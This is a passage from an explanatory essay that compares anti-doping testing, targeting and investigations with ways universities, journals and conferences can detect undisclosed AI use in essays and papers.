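#### Do two examiners agree?

Oral exams have long had problems with reliability. In the 1930s Philip Hartog and Edmund Rhodes had two boards separately interview the same 16 candidates, as if for a government post. The first board's top candidate came 13th with the second board, and the second board's top candidate came 11th with the first. The correlation between the two sets of marks was only about 0.4.

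Those boards held general conversations, which can lead examiners to reward charm. Examiners can instead agree beforehand on a few questions about the work and on what counts as an adequate answer. They can also mark only whether the student understands the essay, because a pass or fail requires less precision than a mark out of 100. Recording the interview lets a second examiner check a fail.

#### Anxious students

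A student who freezes in conversation may look like one who never read the essay. In a study published in 2012, Mark Huxham and colleagues randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions aloud or in writing. The students who spoke did significantly better on average, and the researchers found no group that the oral test disadvantaged, though students tended to be more nervous about speaking. Averages can also hide the results of a few students with severe anxiety or a stammer, and a study of this size would probably miss any disadvantage to them.

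Examiners also know who they are talking to, so an accent or a familiar face can affect the result, whereas universities can mark written work anonymously. Universities can reduce these risks by telling students beforehand what kinds of question to expect, and by letting those with a documented need type their answers in the same room.

#### What it costs

Interviewing 300 students for 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, or about two working weeks for one lecturer. Rereading each essay for 10 minutes beforehand adds 50 hours, and a second examiner at the interviews adds another 75. Interviewing a random tenth of the class takes 7.5 hours, plus 5 hours of reading, and is enough to make every student expect a possible interview, provided that nobody can predict who will be chosen.

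AI could make it affordable to interview everyone. In late 2025 Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, had a voice AI question 36 students about their course projects and a business case. The interviews averaged 25 minutes and cost about $15 in total. Of the students who answered a survey, 83% found the interview more stressful than a written exam, and 70% agreed that it tested their real understanding. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) describes a similar system and was written by the person who built it. The AI asks questions until it has enough evidence to award or refuse each point on the instructor's marking grid, and a separate program calculates the grade. The design is sensible because the AI doesn't set the final mark by impression, but the system's accuracy still needs independent testing.

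In an oral exam taken at home, as in a video interview, an AI can listen to the questions and display answers. The exam therefore has to take place in a room with someone watching, even when another AI asks the questions. In that case, one supervisor could watch many students at once, with headsets and partitions, which would cost far less than having a person examine each student.

### Code, notebooks and replication in science

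Scientists do most of their work unsupervised, over months, and reviewers see it only when it's finished. Doctoral students usually take an oral exam on their thesis, but authors rarely have to answer questions about a paper face to face before it's published. Scientists rely instead on records that others can check.

The case of the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön shows why the records matter. Around 2000 he published a string of remarkable results on tiny electronic devices at Bell Labs in the United States. A committee that investigated in 2002 found that he had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his raw data. It upheld 16 of 24 allegations of misconduct, partly because the same curve appeared in papers about different experiments. Researchers elsewhere had already tried for years to reproduce his results without success.

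A dated notebook or a raw data file from an instrument is evidence that the work happened. Like a version history, it is stronger evidence when someone other than the author holds it, such as a shared facility that stores each measurement as a machine makes it. This matters more now that AI has made data easy to invent. In 2023 researchers had GPT-4 produce fake clinical trial data that favoured one eye operation over another. Specialists who examined the data found signs of fabrication, but a casual reader would not have noticed them.

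Shared code is easier to check, since anyone can try to run it and compare the output with the paper, but it often doesn't run. Ana Trisovic and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 files of code in the statistical language R that researchers had deposited with their data, and 74% failed at the first attempt. Most of these failures were surely due to carelessness, such as a missing package or a file path that existed only on the author's computer. AI agents can now repair many such errors and rerun an analysis for a few dollars, so journals could routinely test code before publication.

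Replication (repeating the study with new data) is slow, but it is the strongest check because a hidden author can't influence it. In a project published in 2015, 270 researchers repeated 100 psychology studies; 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

None of these checks shows whether a chatbot wrote the paper, because replication depends on whether the result is sound, not on whether the author was an honest human or an undeclared AI. This is already clear in mathematics, where a computer-checked proof is correct whoever wrote it. A journal that cares mainly about whether its papers are true should therefore focus on checking data and code. It needs to know who wrote the words mainly to assign credit and responsibility.

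## Deciding whom to check and how often

Interviewing all 300 students on a course takes about two working weeks, so most lecturers can check only some of them. Anti-doping officials can't test every athlete every day either. Economists use a model called the inspection game to study whom to check and how often.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a student gains *g* by handing in a chatbot's essay undetected and loses *F* if caught. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, cheating brings an average of

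(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *F*

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, once

*q* > *g* ÷ (*g* + *F*)

Suppose a student gains 1 from an undetected essay and loses 9 if caught. Cheating then gains the student nothing on average once the chance of getting caught reaches 10%. That chance is the share of students the lecturer checks multiplied by the share of checked cheats who are exposed. If interviews expose 90% of cheats, the lecturer has to interview about 11% of students. If a check exposes only 10%, the lecturer has to check everyone, and if it exposes 5%, it can't deter this student unless the penalty rises.

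False accusations raise the share of students who must be checked to deter cheating, because honest students then risk punishment too. Suppose a check exposes 30% of the cheats it is used on. If it never accused an honest student, an instructor would have to check a third of the class. If it also led to the punishment of 10% of the honest students checked, the instructor would have to check nearly half.

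### Why both sides randomise

Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, explains why a severe penalty may not make up for rare checks. Under the formula, raising the penalty from 9 to 99 lowers the necessary chance of getting caught to 1%, so a university could check hardly anyone and expel the few cheats it finds.

If officials never tested, athletes would dope. If officials tested everyone and nobody doped, testing would waste money, so officials would be tempted to stop, and athletes would start doping again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. Officials test just often enough to make doping not worth the risk, and just enough athletes dope to make testing worth its cost.

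If a perfect test costs *C* and catching a doper is worth *X* to the officials, they break even when the share of dopers is *C* ÷ *X*. With a cost of 1 and a value of 20, that is 5%. The penalty doesn't affect this share. Raising the penalty from 9 to 19 leaves doping at 5% and cuts the testing rate from 10% to 5%, because officials test less when athletes have more to fear from being caught.

They can avoid this by committing to checks in advance. A university that announces it will check a random 12% of essays, and does so even in years when it expects to find nothing, gets the full deterrent effect of its penalty.

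### Why heavier penalties can backfire

Kirstein also considers a test that costs nothing but makes mistakes. If nearly every athlete were clean, most positives would be false, and a panel that cared about justice would stop acting on them. Doping would then be safe, so some athletes would dope. Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate, *G* the value the panel puts on a correct punishment and *L* the harm it sees in a wrongful one. In the equilibrium with the least doping,

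share of clean athletes = *dG* ÷ (*dG* + *fL*)

If a test catches 90% of dopers and wrongly flags 1% of clean athletes, and punishing a clean athlete does ten times as much harm as punishing a doper does good, 90% of athletes stay clean. If it wrongly flags 5% of clean athletes, only 64% stay clean.

The penalty is missing from this formula too, but it probably affects *L*, because expelling an innocent student is much worse than giving them a zero. If a harsher penalty doubles *L*, the share who stay honest in the first example falls from 90% to 82%, because the panel becomes more reluctant to convict.

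This describes universities better than sport. Strict liability mostly prevents a doping panel from considering how many athletes dope before it acts on a positive test, so the panel is in effect committed to acting on positives. University boards can consider how many students cheat, and those at Washington State threw out many cases that rested on a detector result alone. The model also has worse equilibria, including one in which everyone dopes and the panel punishes everyone whatever the test shows. Kirstein doesn't establish which equilibrium real sports end up in.

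### When cheats compete with each other

Athletes also respond to their rivals. Haugen (2004), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, treats doping as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each athlete does better by doping, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither doped. Weak testing can leave athletes worse off than no testing, because they still dope and now also risk a ban.

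Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, shows that this changes when one athlete is stronger. Suppose the favourite wins 80% of the time when both are clean or both are doped, a doped athlete always beats a clean one, and doping costs 0.45 of the value of winning. Doping against a clean favourite raises the underdog's chance of winning from 20% to 100%, so the underdog has a strong reason to dope. The favourite then has reason to dope too. But against a doped favourite, doping raises the underdog's chances only from zero to 20%, which isn't worth the cost. Once the underdog stops, the favourite has little reason to continue.

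In equilibrium, the favourite dopes 58% of the time and the underdog 42%, and the favourite wins only 73% of the time. Officials who assume that only struggling athletes cheat would miss the athlete more likely to dope. A lecturer who checks only weak students would make the same mistake when the top marks carry a scholarship.

Berentsen proposes setting penalties according to finishing position, which would require fewer tests than uniform penalties. O'Sullivan, in *Asymmetric Doping Effects and Sanctions in Sporting Contests*, similarly derives penalties proportional to prizes. In the inspection game, the chance of getting caught needed to deter cheating depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the gain. A university that scaled its penalties to the weight of each assignment could therefore check weekly exercises and dissertations at the same rate.

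These models leave out a lot. Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, found that adding a third athlete makes the predictions much more complicated. When prizes fall by equal steps from first place to last, either everyone dopes or nobody does, but with other prize structures some athletes may dope while others stay clean. The researchers advise caution in basing policy on two-player models.

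People also care about fairness. *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered* (Eber, 2008) adds a preference for fair play to the dilemma, which in some cases then has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone dopes and one in which nobody does. Athletes in this situation would stay clean if they trusted their rivals to do the same. Students who would rather write their own essays may likewise need to know that their classmates aren't all using chatbots.

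The models usually assume that the inspector wants to find cheats. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) adds spectators and sponsors who leave after a scandal, which leads organisers not to test seriously. If the public can see how much testing is done, a clean outcome becomes possible but not certain. The Aquatics Integrity Unit publishes this kind of information. Its *2025 Anti-Doping Testing Statistics* (2026) give testing figures for each athlete and totals of 5,345 samples from 1,786 athletes.

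### How sport chooses

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Testing* prioritizes targeted tests because random ones don't ensure that officials test the highest-risk athletes often enough. It lists signs of risk, including sudden major improvement, injury, withdrawal from an expected competition, last-minute changes of location, an expiring contract, and a coach or doctor previously involved in doping. Officials don't need reasonable suspicion to target someone.

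The standard keeps random selection as a deterrent but recommends weighting the draw toward higher-risk athletes. Officials must also vary when and where they test. *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* argues that agencies trying to catch dopers should spend money on choosing better targets, since collecting more samples doesn't necessarily produce more positive results.

#### Whereabouts and missed tests

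Drugs used in training may leave no trace by race day, so officials need to test athletes without warning. Athletes in a registered testing pool, who have the strictest duties, tell officials every quarter where they will sleep, train and compete. For each day, they also name a 60-minute slot between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m. and a place where officials can find them. Officials can test them at other times too. The standard requires agencies to plan at least three tests a year outside competition for each athlete in the pool.

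Testing an athlete three times a year instead of once can make a large difference. Suppose a drug is detectable for four weeks of the year, and officials test on random days with a perfect laboratory method. One test has about an 8% chance of catching the drug, and three tests have about a 21% chance. With the gain of 1 and penalty of 9 used earlier, an athlete can expect to gain from doping if tested once a year, but to lose if tested three times. But if the athlete takes small doses that are detectable for only three days in total, even three tests have only about a 2.5% chance of catching them.

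Missed tests and filing failures become an offence only when an athlete has three in twelve months. This protects people who oversleep or forget to update an address, but it also lets a doper avoid two tests by not answering the door. Someone who answers the door and then refuses to give a sample commits an offence the first time. Cashmill (2026), in *ITIA Anti-Doping Rules 2027*, reports that refusal carries a ban of up to four years, and that Marketa Vondrousova, the 2023 Wimbledon champion, received four years after not giving a sample at her home in December 2025.

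Tennis players have had to name a daily slot for testing only when away from tournaments, because nobody knows days ahead when a match will end. From 1 January 2027, players in the registered pool must name one on tournament days too. The ITIA, which runs the sport's anti-doping programme, is moving about 80% of them to another pool that doesn't require a daily slot. It expects the total number of players in the two pools, and the number of tests, to stay about the same.

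The published list won't show which pool each player is in, but players will know their own. A doper in the larger pool still has to give a sample if officials find them, but being absent during a set hour each day will no longer count as a missed test. The change makes sense if the ITIA has kept the riskiest fifth in the strict pool and moves players between pools often enough that the others can't feel safe.

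### Using sudden improvement to pick targets

Hopker, Griffin and colleagues (2023), in *Competitive performance as a discriminator of doping status in elite athletes*, tested whether unusual improvement, one of the standard's signs of risk, distinguished athletes who later received doping sanctions. They used about 340,000 results from 100-metre and 800-metre runners, allowed for conditions such as wind, and estimated how much each athlete had improved over a year compared with others of the same age.

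The paper's summary gives a discrimination score of 0.78 to 0.80, the chance that a sanctioned athlete ranks above an unsanctioned one. Guessing would score 0.5. The scores in the detailed results are lower, at 0.65 to 0.70 for ages 19 to 23 and 0.55 to 0.65 for ages 24 to 29. Uncaught dopers in the comparison group may have lowered all of these scores somewhat.

At age 21, a threshold that flagged 10% of unsanctioned athletes caught 57% of the sanctioned ones. If 20 of 1,000 sprinters will later receive a sanction, the threshold would flag about 11 of them and 98 others. About nine in ten flagged athletes would therefore have no later sanction, so the score can't be used as proof, as Hopker and colleagues acknowledge. But flagged athletes would be about five times as likely as the average sprinter to be sanctioned, so officials with few tests could reasonably test them first. The 57% is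 very uncertain, because the paper lists only three athletes with a sanction in the three years after they were 21.

A discrimination score can mislead. In an earlier study, *A Bayesian Approach for the Use of Athlete Performance Data Within Anti-doping*, Montagna and Hopker (2018) reported a score of 0.97 for a model of shot-putters' results. The test group of 52 athletes included only two convicted dopers, and the model classed both as clean. The score measures only whether dopers tend to rank above other athletes, so a model can score well while giving each doper a low probability of doping.

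### Choosing whom to check for AI use

A lecturer can combine a lottery with a trigger, such as a sudden jump in marks. Suppose 60 of 300 students had a chatbot write their essays, and an interview leads to proof against 70% of the cheats it reaches. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, each cheat must then face at least a one in seven chance of an interview. A trigger picks out half the cheats and a tenth of the honest students, 54 people in all, and the lecturer has time for 60 interviews:

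| Interviews for triggered students | Interviews by lottery | Cheats interviewed | Chance of interview for a cheat who avoids the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 24 | 36 | 18 | 15% |
| 54 | 6 | 31 | 2% |

Interviewing everyone who sets off the trigger catches the most cheats this term. But students will learn what the trigger is, and those who avoid it by asking a chatbot for slightly better work each time will run almost no risk of an interview. The middle option catches fewer cheats, but its lottery keeps everyone's chance of an interview above one in seven. The lecturer should publish the size of the lottery and keep the trigger private. Jumps in marks are probably a weaker trigger than jumps in sprint times, because honest students can also improve suddenly.

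Lecturers can also copy unannounced testing with short supervised tasks, such as a paragraph written in class about the essay due that week. The tasks need to be unannounced because students can cram for one they know about. Some students will miss a task because of illness or work, so a fair rule would allow a couple of absences, as the whereabouts rule does, before requiring an interview.

#### Is it fair to target by detector score or language?

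An AI-text detector's score is at least evidence about the essay, and an interview is a much milder consequence than a penalty. The main danger is that lecturers will interview the same honest students repeatedly. If the detector always flags a student's style and the lecturer interviews 44% of flagged students, as in the middle option, that student can expect about 18 interviews over 40 essays. A university can prevent this by recording when an interview clears a student and then selecting that student only through the ordinary lottery for the rest of the year.

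Language background is different because it isn't evidence that a student did anything. Students writing in a second language may use AI more for polishing, but many courses allow that. Anti-doping authorities do target tests at nations and disciplines they consider risky, and clean athletes in those groups bear the burden. But nerves or an accent can affect how a student does in an interview, while they can't change the result of a urine test.

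Checking one group more often can also seem to justify itself. Suppose 10% of students cheat in each of two groups of 100, and a department checks 40 random students from one group and 10 from the other. A perfect check will find, on average, four cheats in the first group and one in the second, and anyone who counts only cases will conclude that the first group cheats four times as much. Departments should compare cases per check. They should also examine reasons for checking that seem neutral, since checking students whose marks jump may single out those whose English is improving quickly.

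### Does checking deter people?

Kirstein notes that, in studies of crime, the chance of detection seems to influence offenders more than the size of the fine. Evidence from elite sport is mostly indirect. Montagna and Hopker cite research showing that the best women's discus throws got shorter after testing outside competition began in the late 1980s. But East Germany, whose state doping programme had produced many leading throwers, ceased to exist in 1990, so testing can't explain the whole decline. In cycling, extreme blood values became rarer after the passport was introduced, though a switch to smaller doses may explain part of that.

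Two randomised trials in American high schools give more direct evidence, although they concerned recreational drugs. In a trial led by Linn Goldberg and published in 2007, random testing of student athletes made no difference to drug use in the past month, though reported use over the past year was lower at two of four follow-ups. A larger trial for the US Department of Education, published in 2010, covered 36 schools. Where students in sports and other activities faced random tests, 16% reported recent use of the drugs tested for, compared with 22% in schools without tests. Both trials relied on students' own reports, and students who face tests may be less willing to admit drug use.

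The economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audit frequency in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut the share of spending that went missing from about 28% to 19%. Most of the theft continued even when an audit was certain, and officials gave more project jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to punish.

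Warnings appear to deter students from cheating better than promises do. In experiments published in 2015, Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues studied 632 students taking online exams in India and 2,378 online workers. An honour code made little difference, but a stern warning about the consequences of cheating roughly halved it. A 2012 experiment by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found that an online tutorial reduced plagiarism, apparently because students learned what counted as plagiarism, not because they feared getting caught. Some undisclosed AI use may also come from confusion about the rules, which checks won't fix.

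The evidence on AI checks is weaker. On one course, Pangram's flags fell from 42% to 6% once students knew about the checks. The fall is too large to be chance, but there was no comparison class to help rule out other causes. A department could run a better test by telling half its seminar groups, chosen at random, that one essay in seven will lead to an interview. It could then give every group the same short supervised task to see whether the warning had led students to do more of the work themselves.

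## Investigations, informants and independent enforcement

Interviews, lotteries and surprise tests examine one person at a time, and a well-prepared cheat may get past them. Many of the largest doping cases began when somebody who knew about the doping told officials, journalists or the police.

### The syringe in the BALCO case

The coach whose syringe exposed the designer steroid THG first called the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) anonymously on 5 June 2003 and named Victor Conte, the founder of BALCO, as the supplier. The syringe arrived the next day. According to USADA's timeline, a Los Angeles laboratory had identified the drug by mid-July, and in September it reported THG in samples from five athletes.

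KTVZ's *BALCO Fast Facts* identifies the caller as Trevor Graham, who had coached the sprinters Marion Jones and Tim Montgomery. Graham was not a disinterested witness, and in 2008 a jury convicted him of lying to federal agents about his dealings with a steroid supplier. But USADA didn't have to trust him, because chemists could test what he had sent.

Federal agents had been investigating BALCO separately since August 2002. Their investigation produced documents and testimony that allowed USADA to act without a positive test. The sprinter Kelli White accepted a two-year ban in May 2004 for her part in the scheme. Michelle Collins contested her case and lost. The arbitrators found it proved beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the rules require. Montgomery received a two-year ban in 2005, largely because White testified that he had admitted his drug use to her.

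### Lance Armstrong's negative tests

Armstrong's lawyers said he had passed 500 to 600 drug tests. USADA's *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility*, published in 2012, gives a count of fewer than 60 tests by USADA and slightly more than 200 by cycling's governing body. Some of the governing body's tests were probably blood samples that nobody analysed for drugs.

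His team also knew how to pass the real tests. Between 1998 and 2005, laboratories had no test for growth hormone or for transfusions of a rider's own blood. Riders injected EPO into a vein in the evening and didn't answer the door if a tester came. Team staff often seemed to know about tests an hour ahead, which gave riders time to dilute their blood with a saline drip. During one race, Armstrong's teammate George Hincapie learned that testers were at the hotel and texted him. Armstrong, who had recently taken testosterone, dropped out of the race.

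Armstrong also misled officials about his whereabouts. In March 2010 he emailed an accurate two-month calendar to the son of Michele Ferrari, his doctor. Six days later he gave USADA a schedule that left out four of the trips and placed him in Austin, Texas, on those dates. He corrected the entries shortly before he travelled.

More than two dozen people, including 11 former teammates, gave USADA sworn statements, and bank records showed that Armstrong had paid over $1 million to a company that Ferrari controlled. USADA banned Armstrong for life and cancelled his results from August 1998 onward. He refused a hearing, so nobody cross-examined the witnesses, but he admitted doping in a television interview in January 2013.

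Some of the witnesses had an incentive to help. Six of them were still racing and accepted six-month bans, at a time when the rules allowed officials to cut a ban by up to three-quarters for substantial assistance. USADA argued that the witnesses gave up a great deal by testifying, since many lost past results and five lost the chance to ride at the 2012 Olympics. The bank records are a stronger answer to doubts about the witnesses' motives, because they don't depend on anyone's word.

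The riders had kept quiet for years, partly because Armstrong publicly attacked anyone who spoke. Still, a secret gets harder to keep as more people share it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of talking in any year. Over ten years, a secret that one person knows has about a 10% chance of getting out. If 24 people know it, the chance is

1 − 0.99^240 ≈ 91%

People don't decide independently, however. Each may stay silent because the others do, and then several may talk within months of the first.

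### The police raids of Operation Aderlass

In January 2019 the Austrian cross-country skier Johannes Dürr described his own blood doping in a documentary by the German broadcaster ARD, according to WTOP's *Head of blood doping ring convicted sentenced to prison* (2021). The following month, police raided premises in Erfurt, Germany, and the Nordic skiing world championships in Seefeld, Austria, and seized bags of blood.

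The blood led to Mark Schmidt, a sports doctor in Erfurt, who had helped at least 23 athletes from eight countries, according to Reuters. A Munich court sentenced him to four years and ten months in prison and convicted four helpers. Two skiers, Andreas Veerpalu and Alexey Poltoranin, and a coach, Mati Alaver, were among four people who received four-year bans without asking for a hearing, according to Doping.nl. Alaver's offence was complicity.

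Reinfused blood contains no foreign drug, so ordinary tests had little chance of exposing these athletes. But Schmidt had to store their blood somewhere, and police could search for it. Anti-doping officials can demand a urine sample from an athlete, but they can't force their way into a doctor's premises.

### How many cases rest on investigations

Laboratory findings still produce most doping sanctions. In 2019, 377 of the 1,914 confirmed violations worldwide (20%) were non-analytical, meaning they were not based on a positive test, according to WADA's *2019 Anti-Doping Rule Violations (ADRVs) Report* (2021). The share rose to 28% in 2020 (263 of 935), according to WADA's *2020 Anti-Doping Rule Violations (ADRVs) Report*. The pandemic interrupted testing that year, and violations from positive tests fell by 56% while non-analytical ones fell by 30%, so the higher share isn't evidence that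 investigators had become more successful. The non-analytical totals for both years also include offences such as refusing a test, which can be detected without an informant.

The share of violations found through investigations varies widely between countries. In SwimSwam's list of the ten countries with the most violations in 2023, investigations account for 188 of 939 cases, also 20%. Russia had 100 of those 188, and without it the share falls to 12%. Only five of India's 222 violations came from investigations. Ireland had only ever sought sanctions against athletes who failed a test, according to Sport for Business' *Inside the dirty world of international doping*.

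The International Testing Agency's confidential platform, REVEAL, received 68% more tip-offs in 2024 than in 2023 (ITA, 2025). The agency received 1,042 reports from all sources, more than double the 2023 total. These led to 237 enquiries and 38 investigations, or about one investigation for every 27 reports. The agency attributes the rise to greater trust in its reporting system. That is plausible, but 2024 was also an Olympic year, and an agency with more partners will hear from more people.

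UK Anti-Doping received 185 reports in 2025, which led to charges against two people, according to BusinessGhana's *Whistleblowers made 185 reports to doping body*. Informants can use WhatsApp without investigators seeing their name or number, so investigators can ask follow-up questions, which helps them tell a witness from someone repeating gossip. In France, AFLD opened seven investigations into non-analytical violations in 2025, two of them after tip-offs.

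Tip-offs are useful even though few are enough to act on, because a single report can expose dozens of athletes. But informants can have bad motives. Günter Younger, WADA's head of investigations, told an Irish audience that whistleblowers could be "your best asset but also your worst enemy".

### The Russian scheme

Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife, Yuliya Stepanova, was an 800-metre runner who had doped. Stepanov began writing to WADA in 2010, but WADA had no power to run its own investigations until 2015. The couple took secret recordings to ARD, which broadcast them in December 2014.

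In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed the Moscow laboratory, told the *New York Times* that he had helped run an organised doping programme. WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. According to WADA's *The Independent Person Reports* (2018), his first report concluded that the sports ministry had controlled the manipulation with help from the FSB, Russia's security service.

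When a sample tested positive, the Moscow laboratory told the ministry, which decided whether to protect the athlete. If it did, the laboratory reported the sample as negative. McLaren called this the "Disappearing Positive Methodology".

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, foreign experts worked in the laboratory, so staff couldn't simply write down a false result. Instead, officials froze clean urine that athletes had given months beforehand. At night, staff passed the bottles from the Games through a hole in the laboratory wall to FSB officers, who opened the caps. Rodchenkov then replaced the urine with the clean urine.

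The replacement urine had to match the density officials recorded when the athlete gave the original sample. Rodchenkov added water or salt to adjust the density and instant coffee to match the colour, according to McLaren's account, quoted by Sky Sports. Investigators found salt at levels no human body could produce in samples from four Sochi gold medallists, and signs of tampering on the bottles of 12 Russian medallists. McLaren's team reproduced the scratches by forcing caps open, according to Wilson of the Associated Press.

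McLaren's second report found that sample swapping became a monthly routine in Moscow after Sochi, and that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in or benefited from the scheme. WADA (2021) emphasises that the forensic evidence doesn't depend on testimony. That evidence was still much stronger against the system than against any one athlete. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russians whom the IOC had punished over Sochi, because there was too little evidence against them individually.

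The cover-up continued after the reports. WADA made access to the Moscow laboratory's data a condition of readmitting the Russian agency, and obtained a copy in January 2019. A whistleblower had already given WADA a copy dating from 2015. Investigators compared the two and found that someone had deleted hundreds of suspicious results and planted messages to discredit Rodchenkov. WADA imposed four years of sanctions on Russia, which the court cut to two. Cases based on the data continue, and on 27 November 2026 ITA announced that the court had sanctioned four Russian rowers.

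More accurate tests wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the Moscow laboratory detected the drugs and then hid the results. Investigators caught the later deletions because a copy of the data was already outside Russia.

### Keeping host countries out of testing

*WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 WADA's executive committee unanimously approved rules intended to reduce such conflicts of interest. From January 2027, the host country's anti-doping agency may not plan the tests at an Olympic or Paralympic Games or choose which athletes to test. Host-country staff may not collect samples from their own country's athletes unless no other arrangement is practical.

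A WADA working group had recommended making an independent process mandatory at other major events too, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). After complaints about cost and logistics, WADA left that choice to each sport's international federation. The Olympics already used independent planning, so the mandatory part mostly formalizes existing practice. These rules alone would not have stopped the Sochi scheme, which swapped samples after collection.

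Six days before the vote, Sara Carter, director of the White House drug policy office, urged the IOC's representatives to vote against the rules, warning of higher costs and difficulties for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. Flying in sample collectors does cost money, but the United States also had an interest in objecting, since it is hosting those Games and the rules restrict its own agency.

The United States had no vote because it had lost its seat over unpaid dues. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that the country has withheld all its dues for 2024, 2025 and 2026, a total of $11.4 million, in protest at WADA's handling of the 23 Chinese swimmers. Congress has set aside $3.7 million on condition that outside auditors first review WADA, which has rejected that demand.

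That sum is only about 7% of WADA's growing budget, which is $56.3 million for 2027. But Russian money is missing too, WADA's risk committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk, and WADA has cut some research grants planned for 2026. The Americans have a reasonable complaint about the swimmers, but a government that can withhold money after a decision it dislikes can influence the next one.

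### Traces that amount to a confession

An investigation into AI use can start with an author's carelessness. In 2023 the French computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac noticed the words "Regenerate response" in a published physics paper. They were the label on a ChatGPT button, which the authors had copied along with the answer. The publisher retracted the paper. Volunteers now search for such phrases systematically, and Alex Glynn, a researcher at the University of Louisville, has collected hundreds of examples.

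Invented references are harder to see but easy to prove. In January 2026 the detector company GPTZero reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 papers that the NeurIPS conference had accepted the previous year, around 1% of the papers it scanned. GPTZero profits from such discoveries, but anyone could check them by searching for the cited works. A wrong year or misspelled name may be a human slip, but a reference whose title, authors and journal match no real publication is much harder to explain.

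An invented reference violates the ICLR conference's code of ethics whether or not AI produced it, which makes enforcement simpler. Reviewers who post reviews full of false claims can have their own papers rejected, and authors can report such reviews confidentially with evidence.

ICLR also publishes its reviews and discussions, and its organisers thanked outsiders for analysing them in bulk. Someone reading one paper may not notice that another is a lightly reworded version of it, but a volunteer with all the submissions can compare them in an afternoon. Most universities can't share students' essays with outsiders.

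These traces are becoming scarcer, since current AI systems can look up a reference before citing it.

### Classmates and sellers

Armstrong needed a doctor, a courier and cooperative teammates to dope, so many people could testify against him. A student can use a chatbot alone at home, so informants are much less useful against ordinary AI cheating than against doping, unless students boast or share answers.

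Students are also reluctant to report one another. Princeton's honour code required students to report cheating they saw, but the university still decided to bring back exam supervisors. A classmate competing for the same grades may report a rival out of spite. Interviewing the accused student is a sensible response to a tip, because it does little harm if the tip is wrong. Universities could also copy cycling's reduced bans by offering leniency to students who identify whoever sold them answers or organised the sharing.

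Organised cheating leaves more witnesses and records than a student cheating alone. In 2014 journalists in Sydney exposed MyMaster, an essay-writing business used by hundreds of students at Australian universities. Its records showed orders and payments. Investigators could take the same approach to a service that feeds answers to exam candidates, since it also has staff, customers and a bank account. One seller's records can identify more cheats than running thousands of essays through a detector.

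Australia made it a crime to sell cheating services to university students in 2020, and England did so in 2022. These laws suit essay mills better than chatbots, which have many legitimate uses. Software that rewrites AI text to escape detection is harder to classify, since its sellers can call it a writing aid. Schmidt went to prison for supplying athletes, but Roy Lee, whom Columbia suspended over his hidden interview program, went on to raise millions of dollars from investors for a company built on the same idea.

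AI companies can also withhold help during major exams. During China's national college entrance exam in June 2025, several of the country's chatbots, including Alibaba's and Tencent's, stopped analysing photographs of questions. This was possible because millions of candidates sat the same exam at the same time. No company could do this for a take-home essay set by one lecturer, and a student could always turn to another model.

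### Who benefits from not finding cheats

The Moscow laboratory belonged to the state whose athletes it tested. Nobody has shown anything comparable in universities, but they also judge people their income depends on. Fees from international students make up almost a quarter of British universities' income. A university that expels a student loses that student's fees, and a contested case takes up staff time and may end in court. Employers eventually notice when graduates lack the skills their degrees are meant to certify, but the damage to a university's reputation comes slowly and other universities share it.

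Academics who raise such problems may suffer for it. In 2019 Gerd Schröder-Turk, a mathematician at Murdoch University in Australia, publicly criticised the university's admission of international students with poor English. In the legal dispute that followed, Murdoch sought damages from him for lost income but later dropped the claim.

Publishers that charge authors for each accepted paper also lose money when they reject one. Hindawi, which used this model, retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023 because of organised fraud that outside volunteers had helped expose. Its owner, Wiley, then abandoned the brand, so a lax publisher can eventually lose more than it earned.

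Conferences need reviewers, and ICML's own survey suggested that strict AI rules would drive some away. ICML still punished 506 reviewers, which shows that an organisation can enforce its rules even when it has a reason not to. Enforcement was easier because most of the offenders had their own papers under consideration and couldn't leave without losing those papers. A journal that relies on unpaid volunteers doesn't have this leverage over its reviewers.

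Like Grammarly, QuillBot profits from both AI writing and AI detection. It offers an AI detector alongside a tool that makes AI text sound more human. Such a firm gains nothing from a detector that catches its own customers. Firms that sell only detectors are instead biased toward finding AI use.

### Could AI use have its own WADA?

Akbari, the exam-company founder who compared AI cheating with doping, wanted a body like WADA for education. WADA has power because countries and sports want to take part in the Olympics, and those that break its rules can lose their place, their flag or the right to host. Education has no competition that every institution must enter. Regulators could require universities in their own countries to meet standards, and research funders could refuse to pay for papers in journals that don't meet them, but no single body could impose rules everywhere.

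Such a body could define standard terms, such as "proofreading only" or "AI for research but not drafting", and let each teacher choose among them. Students moving between courses would then at least know what the words meant. The body should not write a list of banned uses, since the right rule depends on the assignment.

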